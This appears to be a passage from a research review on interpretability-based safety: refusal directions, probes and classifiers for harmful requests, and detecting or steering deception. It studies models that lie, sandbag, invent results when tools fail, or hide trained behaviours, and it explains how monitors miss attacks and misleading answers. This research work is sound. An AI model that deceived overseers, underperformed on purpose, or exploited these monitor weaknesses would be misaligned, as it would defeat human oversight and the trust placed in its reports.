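Suppose c and all the u_i have length one and are at right angles to one another. Any two category directions then have an overlap of 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found. Adding α times any r_i raises the score along the core by α/√2, or about 0.71α. If the decision to refuse depends only on the core, every category direction has the same effect on how often the model refuses, though the u_i can still affect the wording.

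The same model explains why removal transfers poorly. Suppose that a request about crime scores 10 along the core and 10 along its own part, and that the language model refuses whenever the core score exceeds 4. Removing another category's direction only lowers the core score from 10 to 5, so the language model still refuses. Adding that same direction at a strength of 6 to a harmless request with a core score of zero raises the score to 4.2, which causes a refusal. A direction can therefore cause refusals when added but fail to prevent them when removed, even though its link to the decision is the same in both cases.

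Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide some evidence of a shared core. For each category, Joad and colleagues ranked SAE features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. At the layer where they steered Gemma, any two categories shared between 767 and 977 of their top 1,000 features. Steering with an average of only the top ten features produced the same kind of trade-off as before, while random features had much weaker effects. However, lists this long may include many features that hardly distinguish refusals from answers, so the overlap probably overstates how much the categories share.

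A shared core can't be the whole explanation, because some pairs of directions barely overlap and still produce refusals. Later layers could convert different signals into the same output, just as several brain regions could make a mouse freeze through one group of neurons in the amygdala. This would also fit the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. Backup mechanisms may also make refusal harder to remove. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues on refusal features that stay inactive until an intervention suppresses earlier ones.

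A single refusal control is convenient for safety engineers but imprecise. Turning it up to stop a model from helping with crime also makes the model refuse more harmless questions, and using the crime direction instead of another does little to prevent this. Targeted changes would have to use the category-specific parts, which in these experiments mainly affected the reason the model gave for refusing.

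### When a harmful concept can be erased cleanly

Some defences try to erase harmful concepts from a model's activations, so that the model can't act on them even if a jailbreak stops it from refusing. Whether this is possible without damage depends on how the model represents those concepts. *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* (Yang, Chen et al., 2025; presented at ICML 2026) showed that clean erasure is feasible in linear settings but not in the general nonlinear case.

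Suppose that a model represents requests with two numbers, one for sedatives and one for hiding a taste in food. A question about a sleeping pill is (1, 0), and a question about hiding vegetables in a child's dinner is (0, 1). Both are harmless, but a request for help secretly drugging someone's meal is (1, 1). The harmful request's score along any direction is the sum of the two harmless requests' scores. So if removing a direction changes the harmful request, it also changes at least one of the harmless ones. If the model represented harm with a separate third number, an engineer could erase that number without changing either harmless request.

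Yang and colleagues propose training the model so that a simple edit works better. Their method, COCA, rewrites the training data so that the model first identifies any unsafe concept in a request and then decides how to respond. This simplifies the boundary between harmful and harmless activations. After this training, erasure made both familiar and new kinds of jailbreak less successful, and the models still performed well in mathematics and programming. These results suggest that training can make a concept easier to edit and that its location may not be fixed, but engineers can't use this approach if they have to work with a finished model.

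### Probes that learn the style of harmful requests

A monitor has to recognise harm in requests that look unlike its training examples. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes can fail badly at this. They trained probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion weights, each to separate one collection of harmful requests from one collection of harmless ones. The probes were about 99% accurate or better on held-out requests from the same collections, but caught only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two new collections. One probe on Gemma 3 27B caught none of the harmful requests in one of these collections, yet flagged about 10% of a new set of harmless requests.

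The team then tested what the probes had learned by replacing the dangerous parts of harmful requests with innocent ones and keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three models still flagged 63–92% of these harmless sentences. When the team reworded the sentences to break the pattern, the probes correctly classified 83–100% of them as harmless. Alarming words also triggered the probes, which flagged 40–80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

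A much simpler classifier, which counts words and short phrases without using the model's internals, was 84–100% accurate on the original collections. High accuracy on those collections is therefore not evidence that a probe has found a representation of harm.

Choosing another layer did not help. Probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models detected only 23–46% of the harmful requests in a new collection. When asked directly whether requests were harmful, the same models classified more than 96% of them correctly. The models could recognise harm, but the probes had learned another difference that happened to separate the harmful and harmless training sets.

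This is strong evidence that a high score on familiar data is not enough reason to trust a probe. It is weaker evidence against probes in general, because each was trained on only one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, with at most 500 requests from each. A training set that includes harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones would penalise a probe for relying on style.

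### Monitoring the topic instead

Topics are easier to define than harm, and a topic monitor can help a company keep its assistant within a narrow role. Mallagundla and Patel built such a monitor from SAE features in two small Gemma 3 models (*Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, 2026). It assigns every token one of seven business topics, such as law, finance or healthcare, so it can detect a change of subject partway through an answer.

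The monitor reads 150 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from each of the model's last ten layers. Mallagundla and Patel trained it on 7,000 synthetic conversations that the Gemma models had read but not written, and it also worked on text that those models wrote. Inserting digressions, removing topics or changing their order lowered its score by at most 5 points on a 100-point scale that weights all topics equally. Detectors that used the raw activations matched it only when they were several times larger. The SAE thus made the monitor more compact without adding information that the activations lacked.

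These results do not automatically carry over to harmful requests, because asking how a poison works and asking how to use it on a neighbour can share a topic. Mallagundla and Patel also describe conflicting evidence on SAE features in safety monitors. Smith and colleagues found that SAE-based probes did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar data, while Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE features did better than raw activations at classifying unsafe text. A topic monitor can still be a useful first filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses a fast topic classifier to select conversations for a check that takes more compute.

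### Probes in deployed products

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both developed activation probes for their commercial models, mainly because probes use activations the model already computes and so add very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model used as a classifier would need about 8 billion.

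*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which often resemble legitimate security work. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, partly because many designs average their scores over all tokens. For example, if 100 tokens of an attack each score 5 and 9,900 harmless tokens around them each score −1, the average is −0.94, so a probe with a threshold of zero misses the attack.

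Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution. Kramár and colleagues chose a design that takes the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens, which also makes it less sensitive to a single odd token. This let them train on short prompts and still monitor long ones. Getting similar results by training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much.

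The best probes had error rates comparable to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to classify requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The error rate combines missed attacks with false alarms and gives the most weight to false alarms on unrelated requests, so methods with similar error rates may miss different numbers of attacks. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain produced a lower error rate than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

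Anthropic's system divides the work in the same way to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe monitors every exchange as Claude writes its answer, and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier based on a smaller Claude model. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The probe can raise this many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check.

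The new system needs about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version that sent every exchange to one large classifier. The reduction in refusals is harder to judge. The original system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of that older design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, much closer to the new system's 0.05%. Two intermediate designs without probes refused slightly less, at 0.036% and 0.038%.

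Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, which got the system to answer most of the eight test questions in substantial detail. None of their methods worked on all eight. Attackers had found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to uncover about 3.7, and would uncover one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The result is encouraging, but it does not firmly show that the new system is harder to defeat. People who keep adapting their prompts can eventually get past a fixed monitor.

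On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, Anthropic's probe worked best when it read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, missing about 1.4% of successful attacks. It nearly matched the smaller Claude model that served as a separate classifier, but raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. Google's results show that a single layer can support a useful monitor, but in Anthropic's tests no smaller set of layers contained all the information that the full probe could use.

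## Detecting lies from a model's activations

The words of a response often don't show whether it is a lie. For example, "I don't know" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. A probe could tell the lie from the honest answer only if the model represents the difference somewhere the probe can read it.

### False statements, lies and misleading truths

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false, so a model that learned the wrong date for a battle does not lie when it repeats that date. Because it isn't obvious what a language model believes, researchers rely on working definitions. Kretschmar and colleagues, who collected 72,863 lies and honest responses in a benchmark called Liars' Bench, define a model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie.

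A speaker can also deceive without saying anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the example of a witness named Bronston. A lawyer asked him whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had once had one for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had one himself.

Detectors therefore differ in what they look for. A truth probe is trained on true and false statements and checks whether the model represents its own statement as false. It should catch lies and ignore honest mistakes, but it may miss true but misleading answers like Bronston's. A deception probe looks for an intention to mislead, whether or not the words are true.

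### A probe for instructed dishonesty

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They worked with Llama 3.3 70B, and one of their two training sets contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the recipe:

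1. Tell the model to "pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", or give it the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
2. Under both instructions, put the same words in the model's mouth, such as "The blue whale is the".
3. Stop before the statement is complete, so that the activations can't reveal whether it is true.
4. Fit a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model received.

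The researchers score a new response by averaging the probe's scores over the response's tokens. The probe can't learn to recognise false sentences, because the words are the same under both instructions. It has to use whatever the instruction changed inside the model, which may be an intention to deceive or a sense of playing a character.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on more realistic deception, including responses in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this insufficient for a robust defence.

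The published share of lies caught may be too high. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the published performance only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from the pooled scores of individual tokens, when it should have used the average score of each chat response. With the threshold corrected, the share of deceptive responses caught in a set of roleplaying scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error does not affect the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

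### The cost of false alarms

Even a detector that matched the original figures would be hard to rely on alone if deception is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million responses, a detector that catches 95% of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 honest ones would raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about a hundred times lower.

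A second check can help, as it does in Anthropic's system for blocking dangerous requests. If a second detector with the same error rates but independent mistakes checked only the flagged responses, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. The improvement would usually be smaller in practice because real detectors often make the same mistakes, especially when trained on similar data.

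The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of honest responses the probe is run on. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured theirs on chats unrelated to deception. Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe of this kind flagged many harmless responses in which the model was writing fiction. On a service used by many novelists, the false-alarm rate could be well above 1%.

### One direction or several

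Natarajan and colleagues tested whether one probe can cover different kinds of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the tokens and the layer. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The choice of layer explained 2.7%, though they compared only three layers. A smaller replication on Llama 3.3 70B gave similar figures.

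They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The original honest-or-deceptive instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on separate data, gave 0.721. Choosing the best type of deception for each dataset gave 0.797.

The gain varied greatly between datasets. The original probe already scored 0.984 on data where the researchers had told the model to lie. It scored 0.374 where the model knew the facts but its role put it under pressure to deny them, which means it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697 on the same data. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answered a question about faulty software. The original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps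 because honesty was out of character, while a probe for overt lies classified it as honest.

The gain of 0.108 overstates what to expect on new data, because the researchers chose each dataset's probe after seeing the scores. When they chose a probe using half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so much of the match between probes and datasets was real. In made-up scenarios where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases but was among the three best in only 8. The probes for six of the 16 types, including evasion, forgery and white lies, were nearly interchangeable. Deception in this model seems to involve several directions, but fewer than the number of types people can name.

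Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, compared four accounts of how the Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion weights, might represent deception:

- a single direction;
- a subspace, in which several directions matter together;
- a convex cone, like the cones for refusal;
- no representation of deception at all, with probes picking up entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next word.

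Entropy did not explain the probe's signal, since removing everything that entropy could predict from the probe's scores changed the AUROC by at most 0.004. A single dimension did not explain it well either, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.80. The evidence for a subspace was mixed. No set of dimensions was statistically significant, but probes that used five or more dimensions recovered the signal. Kumar concludes that many features carry the signal, each too weak to stand out.

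Features that are unreliable individually can detect deception well in combination. Suppose a feature's values follow bell curves of equal width for honest and deceptive responses, with centres 0.8 standard deviations apart. That feature alone has an AUROC of about 0.71. Five such features, if they vary independently, have a combined AUROC of about 0.90, and ten reach about 0.96. If the features combine in a simple weighted sum, a monitor can still read them as one direction, but an edit would have to act on all of them.

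### When the misleading answer is true

Berger tested whether truth probes miss deception that involves no false statement. The test used 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that was not false. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what hippopotamuses eat was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras.

Some small models can pick true but misleading answers on purpose. When told to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer for 74 of the 97 questions, Llama 3.1 8B for 67, and Mistral 7B for only 22.

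Berger trained truth probes on the outputs of ten attention heads in each model, using about 6,200 true and false statements. One version presented each statement by itself, and the other presented it as the answer to a question. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Answers flagged as deceptive | Probe trained on bare statements | Probe trained on dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 79–84% | 65–84% |
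| Misleading but not false | 47–57% | 64–83% |
| Honest | 18–28% | 5–19% |

The probes trained on bare statements missed about half of the misleading answers. Those trained on dialogue missed far fewer and raised fewer false alarms, possibly because seeing the question makes an evasive answer easier to recognize. A sentence about predators looks odd only to a reader who knows that the question was about hippopotamuses. If so, the probes may have detected irrelevance rather than deception, and they could still miss a relevant but misleading answer like Bronston's. The models also read answers that Berger had supplied rather than writing their own, so their activations may contain no trace of an intention to mislead.

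### Probes that track wording

Some probes do worse than chance on new kinds of lie, which suggests that they learned something other than lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested seven kinds of probe on Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion weights. The hardest dataset consisted of hazardous questions that the model had shown it could answer, so it was lying when it denied knowing the answer. On this dataset, an ordinary linear probe trained on other kinds of deception had an AUROC of 0.14 in an early layer and 0.13 about two-thirds of the way through the network, where chance is 0.5.

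The activations did contain the information. Moustafa and colleagues also asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, supplied the answer "No", and read the activations at that point. A probe trained on other data scored 0.42 in the early layer and 0.12 in the later one, while a probe trained on half of the same dataset scored 0.94 and 0.95 on the other half. More complex probes and features from sparse autoencoders only occasionally improved on linear probes.

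A probe that had learned nothing would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.14 needs an explanation. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) traces much of the problem to wording. In the version of this dataset for Llama 3.3 70B, the model said it did not know in 125 of the 139 lies, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every such statement, without using activations, therefore has an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that happens to react to these words will score very high or very low, depending on whether they raise or lower its lie score.

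Even a random direction can score highly on this dataset. At the middle layer of Llama, the top 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.926. A probe trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty scored only slightly higher, at 0.936, and it caught none of the 139 lies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary responses. The same kind of probe scored 0.109 at layer 20. Moustafa's within-dataset probes could also have learned the wording, so their high scores need the same caution.

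### Looking for directions that transfer

If a probe fails because it learned the wrong thing, choosing a better direction could fix it without a new model or a more complex detector. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for such directions in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained every probe on roleplaying scenarios and tested it on other kinds of deception. The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on a model's reports about its insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance.

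Yoo and Skapars then restricted the probe to a few principal components, which are directions at right angles along which the training activations vary most. They started with none and repeatedly added whichever of the top 100 components most improved the score on the new kind of deception. The AUROC rose to 0.929 on insider-trading reports with about 15 components, and to 0.832 on underperformance with about 14. Both scores were close to those of probes trained directly on the new data. The roleplaying data therefore contained enough information to set the probe's weights once the misleading components were excluded.

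Choosing those components required labelled examples of the new deception, which an engineer would not have for a kind of lie that nobody has seen. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily, or those that explained the most variation, worked less well. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe the contrast between the texts at each component's two extremes and judge whether it would apply elsewhere. The 19 components it rated highest raised the AUROC to 0.881 on insider-trading reports (78% of the possible gain) but only to 0.662 on underperformance (25%). These results come from one model and one training set.

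Al Zami and colleagues avoided training on lies. They built on work by Mahadik and Skapars, who had a model play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. The difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction. Al Zami and colleagues added ten characters, four of whom deny things they know.

At the middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B, this direction had a mean AUROC of 0.916 across kinds of deception, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. It also transferred better than the probes on Mistral and Gemma models. On a Qwen model it did worse than the probes, at 0.453 against 0.559, and making the model play its characters more convincingly did not fix this.

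The direction still tracked wording. Al Zami and colleagues tested it on the 190 Llama responses worded exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The character-based direction scored 0.721 on these responses, no better than the best random directions (0.733).

To control for wording, they built another direction based on whether the model knows the answer. They wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and put the same denial after each. The difference between the average activations for the two sets scored 0.793 on the identical responses from Llama. It also beat random directions clearly on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies. This is some of the best evidence that a probe can detect a lie by something other than its wording,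 but it isn't conclusive, because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, and an ordinary probe at the same layer did about as well on Llama.

None of these directions works well at a strict threshold. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors on four models, allowing each detector to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. No detector caught half of the lies on any of the models.

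### Signals before the lie

Most of these tests use single answers, but an agent that works through a task in many steps gives a monitor more data. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Qwen3-14B tasks they could not complete properly, for example because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. Nobody told the agents to deceive. Some reported the problem, and others invented a result.

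For each attempt, the researchers found the first step that revealed whether it would be honest or deceptive, and discarded that step and everything after it. They averaged the activations of the remaining steps and trained a detector to compare a new attempt with known honest and deceptive ones. On 500 test attempts, its AUROC was 0.894. A detector trained and tested without the last seven of the remaining steps did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.904.

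The detectors performed better as the agents took more steps. Their mean AUROC was 0.512, close to guessing, when they used only the first step, and 0.800 after ten steps. Li and colleagues did not retrain the detectors for the early steps, so the detectors could have missed an early signal that took a different form.

A monitor that gives this much warning could alert a person before the agent misleads anyone. But the detector may predict deception without detecting an intention to deceive. An agent that keeps trying workarounds after a tool fails may be more likely to eventually invent a result, and the detector could be responding to that persistence. The detector also combines averages from every layer, so its success does not show that the signal is in one place.

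### Lies with a checked belief

Every test so far depends on labels that mark which responses are lies. Labeling is a particular problem for model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the words by reflex.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. Many were based on Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when it describes itself. The ordinary version of this model falsely confessed in 17.5–20% of cases when asked about four hidden behaviours it had not been trained to have. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5% of cases.

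The team therefore trained 13 organisms of its own from those two models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which both write out their reasoning before they answer. The organisms covered seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, underperforming on maths questions in English, or treating the user as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. To create each one, the researchers described the behaviour in an instruction, collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions, and had another model make small corrections. They discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, then removed the instruction and trained the model on the remaining responses.

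This training could have taught the models only to write the right reasoning. To check, the team gave some organisms new tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. In one, a user wanted a sentence about going to the bakery translated into French, where the form of "went" depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms based on Qwen 3.6 used the gender they had learned in 78% of such tasks, and those based on Qwen 3.5 in 60%. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. The gender figures are higher than those for earlier organisms of this type. A perfect score isn't expected, because a model can often answer properly without using the belief.

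Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- **The instruction probe** follows the recipe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.
- **The did-you-lie probe** reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer when someone asks whether it has just lied. Its training data include models that lie and then confess, and models that lie and then deny it.
- **The unrelated-questions detector** asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the conversation, and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards each answer.
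- **The reasoning judge** is a separate language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the written reasoning as well as the answer.

They first tested the detectors on prompted lies. They told 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion weights, to lie about trivia in 64 different ways, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This suggests that greater capability alone does not make lies harder to detect, at least when the model lies on request.

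On the trained organisms, the three detectors that do not read the reasoning did much worse. The table shows medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

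The instruction probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 is close to chance, but its AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance, so part of the failure comes from the threshold. Each threshold was set using ordinary chat responses and may not suit the organisms. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. On that rough estimate, the threshold accounts for about half of the fall from 0.85 to 0.52, and weaker separation between the two sets of scores accounts for the rest. Finding the best threshold would again require labelled lies from the model under test.

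The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on the trained organisms, but the researchers had made them in a way that favoured the judge. They kept only training examples in which the written reasoning revealed the belief, so the resulting models tended to write down the evidence the judge needed. An organism that held the same belief without writing it down would have failed the check and been left out of the test. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning first, the judge scored only 0.53, while the instruction probe scored 0.84. The models also had no instructions to hide their lies from a reader of their reasoning.

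Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for lie detectors. The first is to help investigators decide where to look, which a detector can do if it is often right, even if it only picks up something associated with lying. The second is to support claims such as "this model does not have a secret goal, with 95% confidence", which requires a far higher standard. They consider the first use plausible and the second well out of reach, and the test did not even include models trained to evade the detectors.

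### Why the detectors fail

A probe may fail to detect lies for at least three reasons, which have different implications for whether deception is localized. Deception may be spread over too many directions for any single probe to cover. The probe may have learned a correlate of deception, such as a style or a phrase. Or the model may not believe that its statement is false, in which case there is no lie to detect.

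The best-supported explanation is that probes learn correlates of lying, such as the style of the text. If a probe has learned a style, training it on more varied examples should fix it. Kumar's probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style changed. After training on several styles, they scored about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. The results on wording also support this explanation, as does the gain that Yoo and Skapars got by removing misleading components.

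Separate representations for different kinds of deception can't explain most of the probes' failures to transfer. A linear probe reads only one direction, so training it on many kinds of deception would not help it detect a new one if the kinds had nothing in common. Al Zami and colleagues found that it did help on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth had an average AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one. Without the dataset in which a denial of knowledge gives away the lie, the multi-dataset average was 0.915. One direction can therefore cover much of what these datasets have in common, though the gains that Natarajan and colleagues got from matching probes to types of deception suggest that it does not cover everything.

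Wrong labels and models that lack the beliefs they are supposedly lying about affect more of the literature than is apparent from the scores. One part of Liars' Bench counts a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question as a lie if the model gave the right one in harmless contexts. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the Llama 3.3 70B samples, and its judgments differed from 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. Even a perfect detector would get a mediocre score on such data. Some model organisms may not be lying either. The researchers who built one set of sandbagging models, which deliberately underperform, noted that these "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", so a probe that doesn't flag them may be correct.

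A missing belief is a less likely explanation for the failures on the 13 checked organisms, where the detectors seem to fail for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the instructions they had used to create the gender organisms, without training it on the results. The instruction probe scored 0.50 in balanced accuracy, no better than chance, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the model is instructed or trained to tell it. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model and lost much of its accuracy only on the trained ones. Training must have changed something this probe relies on, even though the researchers had fitted a new probe to each organism. It may have moved or weakened the signal, or replaced deliberate lying with a habit of denial.

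Better model organisms can't fully settle which of these happened. To show that a detector missed a lie, researchers have to establish what the model believed, which requires another way of detecting the lie. Cooney and colleagues used written reasoning. Such a test can't include lies that leave no trace in the reasoning, in behaviour on other tasks or in any other evidence, and a probe would be most valuable for detecting those lies.

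## Trying to switch deception off

To stop a lie, an engineer has to change something the model uses to choose its answer. Many of the probes in the last section detected by-products of lying, such as wording, and changing those may not affect the lie.

### Two experiments on the same model

Two studies from 2025 turned SAE features for deception up and down in Llama 3.3 70B, with seemingly opposite results. Both used a tool from Goodfire that adds or subtracts chosen features while the model writes.

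In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a party game with hidden roles. The model secretly leads the smaller team and wins if the other players elect it president. After five prewritten rounds, they ask which team it belongs to. Lying is against the rules, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models lied at least once. The prompt told them to "play this game ruthlessly to win", so the result does not show that they would lie without encouragement.

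In the steering experiments, the teams were snails and slugs, and Llama was the secret leader of the slugs. The researchers adjusted more than 100 features with labels related to deception, secrecy or identity, on a scale from −1 to +1, but Llama kept answering that it was a snail. The steering tool did work on ordinary topics, since turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

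The researchers found a few exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie but made the text much less coherent. Turning up a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions. This grammar feature affected lying more than most of the deception features did, which suggests that the labels were a poor guide to what the features do.

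Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, mainly studied why models claim to be conscious. They also tested Llama on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA while steering random sets of two to four deception or roleplay features. Llama's answers were truthful 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. Truthfulness was higher under suppression in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare.

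This gap could mean that suppression made Llama more truthful or only that amplification made it less truthful, because there is no score for the unsteered model. The researchers also did not compare the features with unrelated ones, so amplification may have disrupted the model more generally. In a small check on other kinds of content, the average toxicity rating on a five-point scale was 1.00 with the features suppressed and 2.05 with them amplified.

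The number of features does not fully explain why the two studies disagree. Both included a feature labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". Changing this feature by itself altered how often Llama claimed to be conscious in Berg's study, but in the game Llama lied whether the feature was at its minimum or its maximum.

The difference between the tasks explains this better. A model can repeat the misconceptions in TruthfulQA without lying, whereas the game gives it a strong reason to lie. Suppose a model answers falsely whenever some internal score is above zero, and suppressing the features lowers that score by 2. This would correct every false answer with a score between 0 and 2, which could be many of the answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions. If the score in the game is 6, it falls to 4 and the model still lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran few trials and recorded only whether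 the model lied, so they could easily have missed this drop.

Wrong labels probably also contribute. An automatic label describes the texts that activate a feature, so a feature labelled as deception may respond to stories about spies but not to the model's own lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of Gemma 2's lies. The SAE could also split the concept across several features, leaving part of it in features that nobody adjusted.

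### Features for keeping a secret

Suppressing features worked much better in a simpler task. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a random string, told it the string had to stay hidden, and then asked for it. They counted any answer that did not reveal the string as deceptive.

They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. Transcoders let researchers trace how features in one layer influence features in later ones. The researchers traced paths from words such as "hidden" to the answer and collected 112 features that could flip an answer when steered. They then steered the ten features that appeared in the most prompts.

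Suppressing these ten features made the model reveal the string in every case where it had hidden it. Amplifying them made it hide the string in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it. Both effects were larger than those of 100 groups of ten other features from the same list, with a reported p-value below 0.001. But amplification also made the model reveal the string in half of the cases where it had hidden it, so amplifying these features does not consistently make the model more secretive.

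Two of the ten, labelled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", were enough by themselves. Suppressing this pair made the model reveal the string every time, compared with an average of 45.8% for 28 control pairs. Amplifying it made the model hide the string in 17.3% of cases, compared with 3.7%. Lim and colleagues again report p-values below 0.001, but a comparison with 28 control pairs cannot support a value below 1/29, or about 0.03. With 100 control groups, the limit is about 0.01. The results are still significant at the usual 0.05 level, but less strongly than reported.

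The control features could also flip an answer, which made them hard to beat, but the comparison doesn't show how unrelated features would have done. The researchers also subtracted five times each feature's activity, which left it at minus four times its normal strength rather than at zero. This shows that the features can change the answer, but not that the model needs them to keep a secret.

Keeping a secret when told to is also different from lying. Only two of the 112 labels mention deception, while most mention secrets, hiding or privacy. Steering may have worked by weakening the influence of the instruction to hide the string, in which case it would not affect lies the model wasn't told to tell.

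### A circuit for committing to a lie

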